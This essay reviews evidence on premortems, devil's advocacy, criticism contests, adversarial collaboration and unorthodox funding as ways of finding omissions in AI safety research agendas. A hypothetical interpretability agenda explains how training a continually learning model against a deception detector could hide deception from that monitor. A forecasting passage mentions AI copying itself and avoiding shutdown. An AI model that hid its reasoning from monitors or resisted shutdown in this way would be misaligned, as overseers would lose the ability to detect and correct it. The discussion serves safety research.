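Making doubt acceptable can only bring out what somebody already suspects. In one of Klein's examples, a team was preparing software for planning military air campaigns. During the premortem, a man who had been silent throughout the long kickoff meeting said that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. The algorithm's developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. People in the room already knew both the problem and its solution. An AI laboratory may well have employees with similar doubts, and a premortem could be a good way to hear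 them. But if nobody on the team has thought of a problem, only the first mechanism can help.

### Where the 30 per cent comes from

Klein writes that prospective hindsight, or imagining that an event has already occurred, "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for ...". He cites a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Many sources repeat the claim, including EFCOG and *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022).

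Collins explains in *The premortem* that Mitchell and her colleagues compared people who imagined that an event had certainly happened with people who considered that it might happen. The first group gave about 30 per cent more reasons for the event, but the researchers did not assess the quality of those reasons. The study therefore does not support the word "correctly" in Klein's summary.

We can't tell from the number of reasons a team lists whether prospective hindsight helped it find more correct ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a team thinks of ten reasons why its plan might fail, four of which are right, and that with prospective hindsight it thinks of thirteen. If the three extra reasons are all wrong, the team still has four correct ones, and the share that are correct falls from 40 to 31 per cent. If all three are right, it has seven correct ones.

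Even the increase in the number of reasons may depend on what the premortem is compared with. In later experiments at Michigan Technological University, some people held a premortem and others imagined the worst case. The two methods produced similar numbers of reasons when 72 people evaluated their own groups' plans for an engineering task, but the premortem produced more when 82 people evaluated a complex, unfamiliar plan. Asking for the worst case also directs attention to failure, so it is harder to outperform than asking what might happen.

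### What happens to confidence

Several experiments measured people's confidence in a plan. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. The five conditions included a premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons alone. According to Collins, the premortem reduced confidence about twice as much as either list. The comparison with the cons-only list is more informative because both groups looked for faults, but only the premortem group was told that the plan had failed. This supports the idea that certainty of failure makes a difference, at least to people's confidence in a plan.

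The students then suggested solutions, and confidence rose most in the premortem group. That may be reasonable if the solutions would work. But researchers at a safety laboratory could lose confidence after imagining failures and regain it after suggesting untested solutions, without learning anything about their agenda.

Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott used a more ordinary plan in *Premortem*. They asked 53 students to imagine an email from the university's IT department that gave them five days to change their passwords after a possible security breach. Some students imagined that the plan had failed (the premortem), some that it had succeeded, and the rest did an unrelated task. The premortem group lost significantly more confidence than the others (p = 0.024).

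In a second experiment with 43 students, Keysor and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence between students who did a premortem alone and those who did one in a group. If premortems worked mainly by making it safe to speak up, one might expect a larger effect in groups. But the sample was small, and students discussing a password email have little reason to fear speaking up. Keysor and colleagues suggest the premortem led to better ideas, but their results cover only confidence and how well people felt they understood the plan.

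A loss of confidence is also weak evidence that people have found a real fault. Imagining an outcome in detail can make it seem more likely, as in Tetlock's scenario exercises, so explaining a failure should reduce confidence even in a sound plan. The flu and password experiments each used a single plan, so they can't show whether a premortem reduces confidence more in a bad plan than in a sound one.

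The difficulty of the exercise may also affect what people conclude from it. Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, asked students to list either three or twelve thoughts about success or failure before a real exam. The effect on their judgements depended on both the content of the thoughts and how easily they came to mind. A researcher who struggles to think of a twelfth way for her agenda to fail might take the difficulty as a sign that it is unlikely to fail. Klein's instruction to write down every possible reason makes this struggle more likely.

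### The torpedo experiment

The best evidence that premortems reveal overlooked problems comes from an experiment that Gallop, Willy and Bischoff published in 2016. According to Collins, they randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Each team trained in either brainstorming or the premortem, then had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. The torpedo exploded only on contact, and the new fuse would set it off near its target.

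The plan came from a real case in which the original planners had missed some serious risks. A panel of senior faculty, who did not know which method each team had used, scored the risks from the exercise for creativity and plausibility. A risk counted as "quality" if it scored above 70 on both. The panel also checked which teams had named the risks that the original planners missed. Premortem teams found more quality risks, proposed more effective changes to the plan, and were better at finding those missed risks.

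This comes much closer than the confidence studies to testing whether people catch missed problems, because the researchers compared people's answers with what had really gone wrong. They also didn't have to wait years for a plan to fail. But there were only 17 to 25 teams, so roughly ten used each method. Brainstorming may also be easy to beat, since its traditional rules discourage criticism while people are producing ideas. And we can't tell from the panel's plausibility scores how many of the other risks would have been false alarms.

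The teams were also looking for problems with a familiar kind of weapon, a torpedo, and an engineer who knows about fuses can work out a good deal about a new fuse. To find a paradigm-dependent blind spot, they would have had to think of a danger from a weapon that replaced torpedoes. Repeating the experiment with an old AI safety agenda would be difficult, because any AI researcher asked to find the omissions in a 2016 agenda already knows what happened next.

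### Thirty-nine premortems at a nuclear site

EFCOG collected records of 39 premortems that project teams held over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear facility in South Carolina. The premortems identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 each, ranging from 11 to 60. A typical session took about three hours. Afterwards, the teams usually reviewed each part of the project separately to find further risks. Of the 425 risks that entered the projects' official registers, 313 (74 per cent) came from the premortems and the rest came from the later reviews.

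The premortems came before the reviews, so they were credited with every risk that both methods would have found. This raises the 74 per cent that EFCOG treats as a sign of effectiveness. Suppose there are 100 risks and two equally good methods, each of which independently finds 65 per cent of them. The first finds 65, and the second finds about 23 of the remaining 35. The first method then accounts for 65 of the 88 risks on the register, which is also 74 per cent. The Savannah River figures are therefore what we would expect if the premortems were no better than the reviews.

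The reviews did find 112 risks that the premortems had missed, and about the same proportion of them were serious. EFCOG suggests the reviews may have caught these because teams knew more by then or because the reviews used lists of topics as prompts. Either explanation is a reason to use a premortem alongside more systematic methods, such as going through an agenda's assumptions one by one. The records do not show which of the registered risks later caused trouble, so we can't tell whether either method found the right ones.

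### Do people do better afterwards?

*Premortem light* (2016) reports a field experiment that measured performance. In small teams, 48 officer cadets at Michigan Technological University attempted six unfamiliar outdoor challenges. Each team used a short premortem before half of the challenges and its usual way of checking plans before the other half. With the premortem, the teams made better plans and significantly fewer errors. They were also less likely to fixate while solving a problem, and the course took no longer overall.

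Comparing each team with itself rules out differences in ability between teams as an explanation for the result. The reduced fixation is encouraging, because AI safety researchers may cling to one picture of AI. But the cadets could see every object that mattered and quickly learned whether a plan had worked, whereas an AI safety agenda may run for years before anyone discovers that it left something out.

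Linnea Gandhi, Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer had less success in the four studies they report in *Problems with Premortems*, which had 2,345 participants. In these studies, 937 people predicted the results of basketball playoffs, 708 made predictions about fantasy football, 615 set themselves health goals and 85 solved anagrams. Those assigned a premortem imagined doing badly and gave reasons. Others imagined doing well, imagined an outcome without knowing whether it was good or bad, or did none of these. Participants then had a chance to improve their results, for instance by doing research or changing a prediction. The premortem reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success, but did not affect whether people took action.

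It also made people more likely to blame their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. A researcher might similarly blame her agenda's failure on the company cutting her budget, which is easier to write down than a mistaken assumption of her own. The participants worked on personal predictions and goals, so the studies do not test whether premortems help team members speak up.

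### A premortem for an interpretability agenda

Suppose a laboratory has a three-year interpretability agenda. It plans to find the patterns of activity that go with deception in its language models and build detectors for them. An ordinary premortem might use this prompt: "It is October 2029. Our agenda has failed completely. Write down every reason you can think of."

Another version specifies the kind of cause: "It is October 2029. We carried out our whole plan well, but there was still a serious accident because developers had changed how they build AI. What had changed? Which part of our work depended on the old way? What did the new systems do that nobody here was studying?"

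The table gives some invented but plausible answers.

| Ordinary version | Version with a change in how AI is built |
|---|---|
| The detectors worked on small models but cost too much to run on large ones | Models kept learning after release, so the detectors went out of date |
| Two senior researchers left for better-paid jobs | Hundreds of agents planned through shared notes, and no single model contained the plan |
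| The patterns we labelled "deception" turned out to mean something else | Products combined models from several companies, and nobody could inspect them all |
| Management wanted results in six months | New systems planned in a way that our detectors had never been built to read |

The four answers on the left are useful, and the third, about misleading labels, might prevent a serious mistake in the agenda. But all four could be true while the laboratory is still studying a finished language model that it can open and inspect.

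In an ordinary premortem, the easiest answer to "why did it fail?" is likely to be a typical project failure. The participants mostly share the agenda's assumptions, and the projects they have seen fail probably failed because of staff, money or technical difficulties. People also tend to imagine future events as more typical than past ones, even everyday events such as ordering a pizza. Klein's examples do include changes from outside, such as a chief executive retiring or a government agency revising its policies, but managers already know that these things happen.

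A more basic problem is that an agenda with a blind spot can succeed by its own standards. If New York's street cleaners had held a premortem on their programme in the 1890s, they might have suggested strikes, heavy snow or corrupt contractors as causes of failure. They would have had no reason to mention exhaust fumes, which don't stop anyone from sweeping up manure. Similarly, an interpretability agenda could produce excellent detectors, and an accident could still come from something they weren't designed to find. This is why, in the second prompt, the researchers did their work well and there was an accident anyway.

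The three questions in the second prompt also get people to think beyond their first answer. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020) argues that people who work with AI readily believe it can be applied to almost anything, but often oversimplify what would follow. An answer like "Models kept learning" is also too simple until somebody works out the consequences.

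Suppose a developer corrects a model whenever a detector finds signs of deception. If the model never stops learning, each correction also becomes part of its training. The training may remove the deception, or it may only change the internal pattern so that the detector no longer recognises it. Researchers could test this on a small model by penalising it whenever the detector raises an alarm, then building a new detector from scratch. If the new detector finds deception where the old one finds none, the training has hidden the pattern from the old detector. Researchers already worry about training models against the monitors meant to check them, but continual learning could cause this by default.

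The wording of a prompt probably affects the kinds of reasons people give. In the Michigan comparisons with worst-case thinking, the reasons fell into significantly different categories even when their number was about the same. A prompt about a new kind of AI would therefore plausibly produce more answers about new kinds of AI, though the comparisons don't show whether those answers would be right.

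The stipulated version also has disadvantages. Somebody has to suspect the assumption before writing the prompt, and the participants still have to invent the alternative. The prompt also gives them the kind of outside cause that participants in Gandhi's studies liked to blame. Asking them which part of their own work depended on the old way makes that excuse harder to use.

### Asking a language model

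A laboratory could ask a language model to write hundreds of premortems cheaply. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested a related ability in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* They define a crux as a question on which a model's forecasts disagree and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. They asked models to predict the cruxes of forecasts about 59 college basketball games and 15 other events, such as a possible bankruptcy of Frontier Airlines. They found cruxes by comparing many finished forecasts, then checked the models' predictions against them.

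The two lists overlapped less than when the researchers shuffled the labels that marked which list each crux came from. That is a high standard, because two equally good samples of the same questions would on average only match it, but the overlap fell far below it. The examples suggest that the model's predictions were too general. Before one basketball game, a model predicted that free throws might matter, while the finished forecasts differed over whether one team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Just as "we ran out of money" fits almost any project, the free-throw prediction would fit almost any game.

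Only one of the 11 prompts for the non-sporting events was a premortem, so the study is only indirect evidence about the technique. Comparing many finished forecasts would also miss some blind spots. If every forecast relies on the same assumption, the forecasts won't disagree about it, so Reber and colleagues would not count it as a crux.

### Premortems of AI safety agendas

Published premortems of AI safety agendas are hard to find, perhaps because organisations prefer to keep them private. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) used premortems in the American government with a trusted group and no written record. They feared that the results might leak to the press or Congress and reduce support for a strategy, or that participants would use the exercise to weaken a plan. An AI company might worry that a document explaining how its safety plan led to an imagined disaster would one day appear in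 court.

Without a dated record, even an excellent premortem cannot be credited with finding a problem that planners had missed. A laboratory could provide such a record by leaving a sealed copy of the premortem with an outside organisation and agreeing on a date to open it.

The nearest public example is a forum discussion, *What would a pre-mortem for the long-termist project look like?* Longtermists believe that improving the distant future should be a major priority, and many of them work on AI risk. One participant suggested that longtermism might be right, but its community could grow too quickly or some factions could become too powerful. Its values could then drift, and it could neglect the causes it had set out to support. The participant put the chance of this at perhaps 5 per cent. The scenario describes how a social movement could fail, but it doesn't identify a new safety problem.

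Postmortems are easier to find, and they give some idea of what a premortem would have had to predict. *Have we already lost?* (2026) looks back at the plan for AI safety as its author understood it in 2024. It gives reasons for greater pessimism, including that many policy plans failed, AI progressed quickly, some ambitious technical research did not pay off, and the safety community lost its independence by committing itself to the AI company Anthropic. A group holding an ordinary premortem in 2024 could have thought of all of these. If this account is right, ordinary failures caused much of the damage, and a laboratory that held only the specialised version would miss them.

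According to *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, Richard Ngo thinks the AI alignment field's biggest mistake was failing to recognise that science advances by developing new concepts, which eventually replace the old way of seeing a subject. A participant in a premortem ten years ago could have written "we were using the wrong concepts". If Ngo is right, this would have been correct, but nobody could have acted on it without knowing which concepts were missing.

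## Do appointed critics and outsiders find more than an agenda's authors?

In a premortem, the people who made a plan also look for its faults. A laboratory can instead give that job to others through research red-teaming, which here means organised criticism of a research plan, not attacking an AI model to test it. The laboratory could appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the agenda regardless of her own view, invite someone who sincerely disagrees, or offer prizes for criticism from anyone. It could also ask supporters and opponents to work together on a question they disagree about, which researchers call an adversarial collaboration.

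### Playing the critic and being one

The Catholic Church created the office of devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood. In 1986 the management researchers David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan tested whether the idea helped businesses. They compared groups that used devil's advocacy with groups that talked until they agreed. Other groups used dialectical inquiry, in which the critics also propose a rival plan built on opposing assumptions. Both forms of criticism led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. However, the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more eager to keep working together.

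Assumption quality is the measure closest to what an auditor of an AI agenda wants, but later results on it conflict. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task and found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry, though it took longer. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis supports the more modest claim that devil's advocacy works better than following an expert's recommendation unchallenged.

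Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, tried to explain why conflict helped. Groups that used either form of conflict did better than their members did on average when working alone, while consensus groups did not. But a group can beat its average by adopting the ideas of its best member. The result therefore suggests that organised conflict helps a group use what one of its members already knows, but leaves open whether the group can find a problem that none of its members knew about.

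Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist, suspected that role-play was a poor substitute for real disagreement. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes two experiments she ran with colleagues. In the first, each participant used a computer to discuss compensation for an injury with three others, whose messages the experimenters had written in advance. They all favoured a low sum, except that in some groups one person argued for a high sum. Participants learned either that this was her real opinion or that the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate, but her arguments were identical in both cases.

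Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides more evenly. Those who had faced a devil's advocate came up with more reasons for the view they already held.

The second experiment gave people a management problem and measured the number and quality of the solutions they suggested. It included a devil's advocate who everyone knew believed what she was arguing. The only difference between her and the sincere dissenter was that the experimenter had asked her to play the part, yet only the sincere dissenter led people to suggest more solutions. One possible reason is that there is no point in trying to change the mind of someone who is acting.

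These experiments measured how criticism affects the people who hear it. They didn't test whether sincere critics find better objections than appointed ones, because the experimenters wrote the objections. Outside the laboratory, the difference could be large, since a sincere critic may have spent years on her argument and an appointed one only an afternoon.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, put 201 employees and managers into groups of three whose members either all preferred the same option or disagreed, and had some groups use devil's advocacy. They then measured whether each group mainly looked for information that supported its preferred option. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did, partly because of its effect on confidence. So losing confidence can be useful if it leads people to look at evidence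 they would have skipped.

An AI laboratory that wants to test its agenda against brain-like AI should therefore invite someone who expects it, such as Steven Byrnes, instead of asking a colleague to pretend to. The laboratory may still reject the critic's objections. The Catholic Church abolished its devil's advocate in 1983 and later invited Christopher Hitchens, a fierce critic of Mother Teresa, to argue against her sainthood, but it decided his argument was irrelevant.

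### What prizes have bought

Three contests in 2022 and 2023 offered money for criticism. Effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible and fund much AI safety work, asked for criticism of their own movement. GiveWell, which recommends charities, asked for critiques of its cost-effectiveness estimates. Open Philanthropy asked for challenges to its views on AI.

| Contest | Entries | Prize money | What the judges wanted | Effect on funding |
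|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism and Red Teaming Contest, 2022 | 341 | $120,000 | Errors in existing work and tests of important ideas | One critique, also sent to GiveWell, bore on $2 to $8 million |
| Change Our Mind Contest, 2022 | 49 | About $120,000 | Changes that could alter a charity estimate | Possible shifts between charities, none expected to be added or dropped |
| AI Worldviews Contest, 2023 | 135 | $225,000 | New considerations about when AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be | None announced with the results |

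The critique with the clearest effect on funding came from three researchers at the Happier Lives Institute, who argued that GiveWell was wrong to assume that the benefits of deworming children stay constant over time. GiveWell expected the correction to lower its estimate for deworming by 10 to 30 per cent, and calculated that it would have influenced $2 to $8 million of funding. The researchers published the critique before GiveWell had a contest, and it helped inspire one.

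GiveWell's contest brought in about 100 separate suggestions. One of the two winning entries was likely to change the estimate for a water programme by 5 to 10 per cent. In the other, Noah Haber argued that a funder that always picks the programme with the highest estimate will tend to pick programmes whose estimates are uncertain and too high. GiveWell already knew about this problem but had never fully dealt with it. EA Forum's *GiveWell Change Our Mind Contest* lists a later GiveWell post on how it planned to approach uncertainty, so the entry may have helped to make the problem a higher priority.

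The closest thing to a new omission was a question about how common iron-deficiency anaemia is in India. GiveWell had not considered this question and thought it worth investigating, but did not expect the answer to change its view of iron fortification much.

GiveWell publishes its calculations, so a critic can change one number and see how the result changes. Nobody can do this with an AI safety agenda, so judges in a contest about AI have to assess arguments mostly by whether they are persuasive. According to *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, judges looked for considerations that changed their beliefs. Schukraft (2023) named six winners in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. When a reader asked what had changed, Schukraft replied that the winning entries had not changed even the judges' views "a ton".

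The contest's questions probably limited what it could find. Entrants had to write about when advanced AI would arrive or how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. One winner argued that interest rates would be higher if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon. Another estimated a less than 1 per cent chance that models become deceptive by default. If correct, such arguments would change how much money a known danger deserves, but they don't identify one that nobody has listed.

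Alex Bates, who described himself as a relative outsider to effective altruism, won prizes in all three contests. He used methods for handling uncertainty that are standard in health economics, and his entries on GiveWell show how useful borrowing from a neighbouring field can be. In the AI contest he applied similar methods to people's estimates of the steps that would lead to a catastrophe. Jaime Sevilla, commenting on the results, objected that this treated a forecaster's answers about different steps as independent.

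Suppose, for example, that half of all forecasters give each of two steps to catastrophe a probability of 0.9, and the other half give each step 0.1. The first group's probability of catastrophe is 0.81 and the second group's is 0.01, for an average of 0.41. If an analyst draws the two answers at random from different people, the average is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The method alone lowers the figure, since no forecaster has changed their answers. An outsider who brings a good method to a new field may not know where it fails there.

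### A warning that won nothing

One entry in the 2022 contest on effective altruism argued that the movement had become dependent on Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It warned that people would be tempted to adopt views that suited him, and that the movement was not acknowledging this conflict of interest. The entry won no prize, although one judge later listed it among those worth reading. FTX and its charitable fund collapsed in November 2022, soon after the results came out. Open Philanthropy (2023) described its own contest as a successor to a larger AI contest that the fund had been running.

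The entry did not predict FTX's failure or reveal Bankman-Fried's fraud. But it was dated, and a charity that took it seriously could have looked for other donors. The contest brought in a useful warning, but the judges valued other entries more. A laboratory that holds a contest should therefore keep the losing entries and reread them later.

One of the judges also noticed that entries attacking the movement's foundations tended to make vaguer recommendations. Questioning a basic assumption takes a lot of work, working out what should follow takes much more, and few people do both. This is a serious problem for anyone using contests to find paradigm-dependent blind spots, because an entry that identifies one has to question a basic assumption and be precise enough to act on.

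Contest rules can make the problem worse. In *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, Zvi Mowshowitz asked which kinds of criticism the announcement implied the judges would not reward. He also listed 21 assumptions that he thought effective altruists rarely stated. The judges gave him an honourable mention, but many of them disagreed with the list. The physicist Michael Nielsen, who won a prize, suggested a second panel of people strongly opposed to effective altruism. Comparing the two panels' choices would show which criticisms only outsiders thought important.

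### Opponents on one team

Judges can set aside a critic's entry, but in an adversarial collaboration both sides have to agree on what to test. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2025) argues that social scientists who disagree often keep working separately, producing results that nobody can combine to settle the dispute.

In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute reported such a collaboration on AI risk, in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics exchanged arguments over several weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 fell from about 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' median stayed near 0.1 per cent. The two sides also looked for questions whose answers would bring them closer together. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid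 being shut down.

The collaboration hardly changed anyone's mind, but it did give both sides a fairly clear signpost. Such a collaboration is less promising as a way to find omissions, because two people don't disagree about a problem neither has thought of. Opponents would be more useful to an auditor if they came from different fields and each had to list what the other's agenda left out.

### Does the field share one outlook?

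The value of outsiders depends partly on how alike the insiders are. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued in 2024 that ideas from effective altruism and the study of existential risk had produced a close community around AI safety. They examined its online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and argued that these reinforced one another. They concluded that the community's research had converged on a narrow set of technical solutions and took little account of work outside its disciplines and ideology. If they are right, even an open contest may mostly reward the kinds of criticism the community already values.

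*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case about research on aligning AI with human values. Most of the 94 papers it reviews did not define values, and many used people's preferences instead, such as which of two answers a person likes better. The paper adds that developers increasingly use AI systems in place of human raters, which could remove one of the few ways people can contest the values a model learns.

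The way they chose the papers makes the finding less surprising. They started with four well-known papers, collected 576 others that cited them, and then narrowed these down. All four starting papers deal with learning from people's preferences or feedback, so the sample was bound to contain many papers that use preferences. A sample that started with work on interpretability, or on proving properties of software, might look quite different. The finding is also not fully independent support for Ahmed's earlier argument, since she is an author of both papers.

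Many AI safety researchers reply that outside critics don't know enough about the technology to find real gaps. There is some evidence for this. GiveWell received several entries proposing changes that closely resembled what it was already doing, because the entrants had not understood its spreadsheets, though GiveWell blamed its own presentation. Smart and colleagues repeat an argument that designers know how their models work because they built them. Designers choose a network's structure and how to train it, but training sets the billions of numbers inside it, and interpretability researchers are still trying to work out what those numbers do.

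But the reply applies only to some kinds of omission. A critic needs technical knowledge to say that a detector will fail on a model that keeps learning, but much less to notice that a paper about human values never says what they are. The critics also don't divide neatly into insiders and outsiders. Smart and two of his co-authors work at Google Research or Google DeepMind, and they bring in ideas from anthropology and philosophy. When Smart and colleagues began reading, they did not have a question about whether a paper defined values, because they had assumed that it would. They added the question after seeing how few did.

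### A critique put to the test

Gerrit Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) is a useful test of what a broad critique can add. Großmann argues that alignment has no clear target, because human values conflict and change, and that even with a clear target, nobody can guarantee that a complex system will meet it in every situation. Großmann also argues that systems that did meet it could still harm society through their effects on one another and on institutions.

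For the second claim, he cites mathematical results showing that no general procedure can check every possible program for this kind of property. He accepts that these are worst-case results and that particular systems may be much easier to check. The critique is strongest against people who think alignment can be solved once, after which AI development can safely go ahead. It is weaker against Google DeepMind's agenda, which plans to test and correct each generation of systems. Shah and colleagues had also named harms that arise from interactions between many people and AI systems, where no single one is at fault, and had chosen to concentrate on other risks, so Großmann's third claim mostly describes a known gap in that agenda.

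Großmann's first claim includes the more specific idea that AI systems may change the values people use to judge them, which he calls performative target shift. As an invented example, suppose that 30 per cent of users approve when an assistant makes decisions without asking them. Three years later 60 per cent approve, although the assistant behaves as before. A developer who measured alignment by approval would conclude that the assistant had improved. To check, the developer could ask people who rarely use AI the same question.

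This problem would have been hard to see from the 2016 agenda, because a robot that mops floors doesn't change what its owners believe. It therefore fits the pattern of a paradigm-dependent blind spot. But Großmann did not discover it, since he cites work on it from 2024. His critique may still be useful to a laboratory that has overlooked the problem. A laboratory could test whether the critique is useful by giving its agenda's authors a list of the specific problems it raises and asking which ones they had already considered.

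### Rules that require criticism

Critiques like these usually depend on somebody deciding to write one. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes rules that would make criticism routine. Journals, funders and laboratories would score research against eight principles, including independent verification and a structured account of what remains uncertain. Navaie wants researchers to treat each safety claim as a conjecture that must survive severe tests, much as aircraft makers must show that particular failures will not happen.

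Navaie checked ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their own limitations in substance, but none cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack on its central claim. With a sample of ten, the true share of papers that cite such a check could still be as high as about 28 per cent. The test also disadvantages new work, because other researchers usually replicate a result after its publication, so a paper can seldom cite a replication of itself. Looking for replications a few years later would be a better test.

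Such rules are good for catching false claims and may catch unsafe systems. They are less useful for finding omissions, because a verifier starts from what the researchers have claimed. If an agenda contains no claim about systems that learn after release, the verifier has nothing to replicate on that subject. To find omissions, funders could also require any team with a large agenda to pay a sincere critic from another field and publish the critic's list of missing problems with a reply.

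Navaie recognises that the first laboratory to adopt stricter rules may lose ground to those that don't. He also reports a trial in which agreement in scoring eight papers was 0.79 on kappa, a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The rules are therefore clear enough to apply consistently. He leaves the question of whether they improve research to later stages of testing.

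### AI models as critics

An AI model can criticise an agenda at any time, at almost no cost and without the risk of offending a boss. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) tested an AI devil's advocate in groups where some members had more power than others. The researchers hoped that people in a minority would speak more freely after the AI had disagreed with the majority. They studied whether these people felt safe to speak and expressed their opinions, and how satisfied they were.

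In a related experiment, with 96 people in 24 groups, the AI either wrote its own counterarguments or reworded those of the minority. A junior researcher could use the second version to raise a doubt about her laboratory's agenda anonymously. That could be valuable, but the AI would only be passing on a doubt she already had. If Nemeth is right about role-play, people may take little notice of counterarguments that the AI produces on instruction, since they know it would argue the other side if asked.

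A deeper worry is that a model trained on the field's literature will miss the same problems the literature misses. Großmann cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) that makes this influence plausible. After further training on texts describing how researchers evaluate AI, models refused more harmful requests on safety tests. Training on texts about AI safety can therefore change a model's behavior, though refusing a request is very different from overlooking a problem.

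The indirect evidence on using AI models as critics is discouraging. In Reber and colleagues' study of forecasting cruxes, models gave overly general answers. AI judges also share errors, which suggests that asking several models may not help much.

Researchers could test the worry by training two models on text written before 2017, one of them without any writing on AI safety. Both would then criticise the 2016 agenda. People who did not know which model wrote which list of problems would count how many later arose and how many were false alarms. If the model that had never read about AI safety did better, the literature would be narrowing what models notice. Both models would have to be good enough to write useful criticism, which may be difficult with so little training text.

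A laboratory can run an easier check now by asking a current model for 20 problems that the laboratory's agenda omits, then searching other published agendas for each one. If 18 of them turn up, the model has mainly summarised the field, which could still help a laboratory that has read too little of it. A specialist would need to examine the other two, because a problem that appears in no agenda may be a discovery or may make no sense.

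## Does funding unorthodox research reveal what the mainstream missed?

A critic usually spends a few days on someone else's agenda, but some omissions may show up only after years of work from different assumptions, when a researcher runs into problems that others never encounter. Steven Byrnes has spent years on the idea that powerful AI will resemble the human brain, which led him to worry about overseers who have not learned what their system has learned. A funder who wants more discoveries like this could pay for unorthodox research, meaning work that rejects an assumption most funded agendas share.

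There is fairly good evidence that scientific fields discourage unusual work. It is much less clear that funding more of it would reveal problems the mainstream has missed, because unorthodox researchers mostly seem to offer new answers to questions other researchers are already asking.

### Why sensible people crowd onto one approach

Suppose, with invented figures, that ten researchers want to detect deception in an AI model, either by inspecting its internal activity or by cross-examining the model. Inspection has a 60 per cent chance of success if all ten work on it, and 55 per cent if eight do. Cross-examination has a 20 per cent chance with two people. If each researcher chooses the approach more likely to work, all ten will choose inspection. But if two chose cross-examination, and the approaches succeeded or failed independently, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.45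 × 0.8, or 64 per cent.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that ambition can help with this kind of problem. If the people behind a successful approach share the credit equally, each of the ten inspectors can expect about 6 per cent of the credit for a detector. An inspector who switched to cross-examination and worked on it alone might have a 12 per cent chance of success, and she would keep all the credit. She would do better to switch, even though cross-examination is less likely to work, and the group would probably gain too. But if funders and journals were only half as likely to back her, her 12 per cent would fall to 6 and she would have no reason to switch.

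In 2009 Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon simulated scientists searching a landscape. Each point was an approach to one research topic, and its height was the significance of what a scientist would learn by using that approach. "Followers" tended to copy approaches that others had tried, while "mavericks" avoided those approaches. The mavericks did much better than the followers, and adding a few mavericks to a population of followers made the followers more productive too.

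Two papers in 2015 corrected this result. J. McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson identified errors behind Weisberg and Muldoon's conclusions and showed that deliberately seeking novelty is not always the best way to search. Johanna Thoma thought some of the original modelling choices were implausible. In her version, a mixture of explorers and followers did help, as long as the scientists were not too inflexible or too ignorant of one another's work. So there is still a case for some exploration, but a funder can't use these models to decide how much of it to fund.

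Kevin Zollman's 2010 model gives another reason to keep a minority approach alive for a while. In it, scientists choose between two options and learn from their own results and their neighbours'. A few unlucky early results can persuade everyone to abandon the better option, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Zollman's example is stomach ulcers. After a large study in the 1950s found no bacteria in the stomach, most doctors stopped considering that bacteria might cause ulcers, until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed in the 1980s that they did. In the model, either slow communication or stubbornness can prevent this early agreement, but when both are present the scientists disagree for too long. Later work by Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found that limiting communication helps only when the question is hard to settle, as many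 questions in AI safety are.

However, in all of these models the scientists already have their question. Kitcher's scientists choose a method for answering it, Weisberg and Muldoon's explore a single topic, and Zollman's doctors knew that ulcers were a problem. The models therefore explain how a field can miss a solution to a known problem. Somebody looking for an unusual solution may also find a problem the field has missed, but the models don't estimate how often this happens.

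### What happens to new ideas in other sciences

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) tested whether reviewers mark down novelty by altering a real grant competition at an American medical school. The team recruited 142 researchers as reviewers and gave each of them 15 proposals, chosen at random from 150 on endocrine disease. Applicants and reviewers did not know each other's identities. A librarian labelled the proposals with standard medical keywords, and the team measured each proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the literature.

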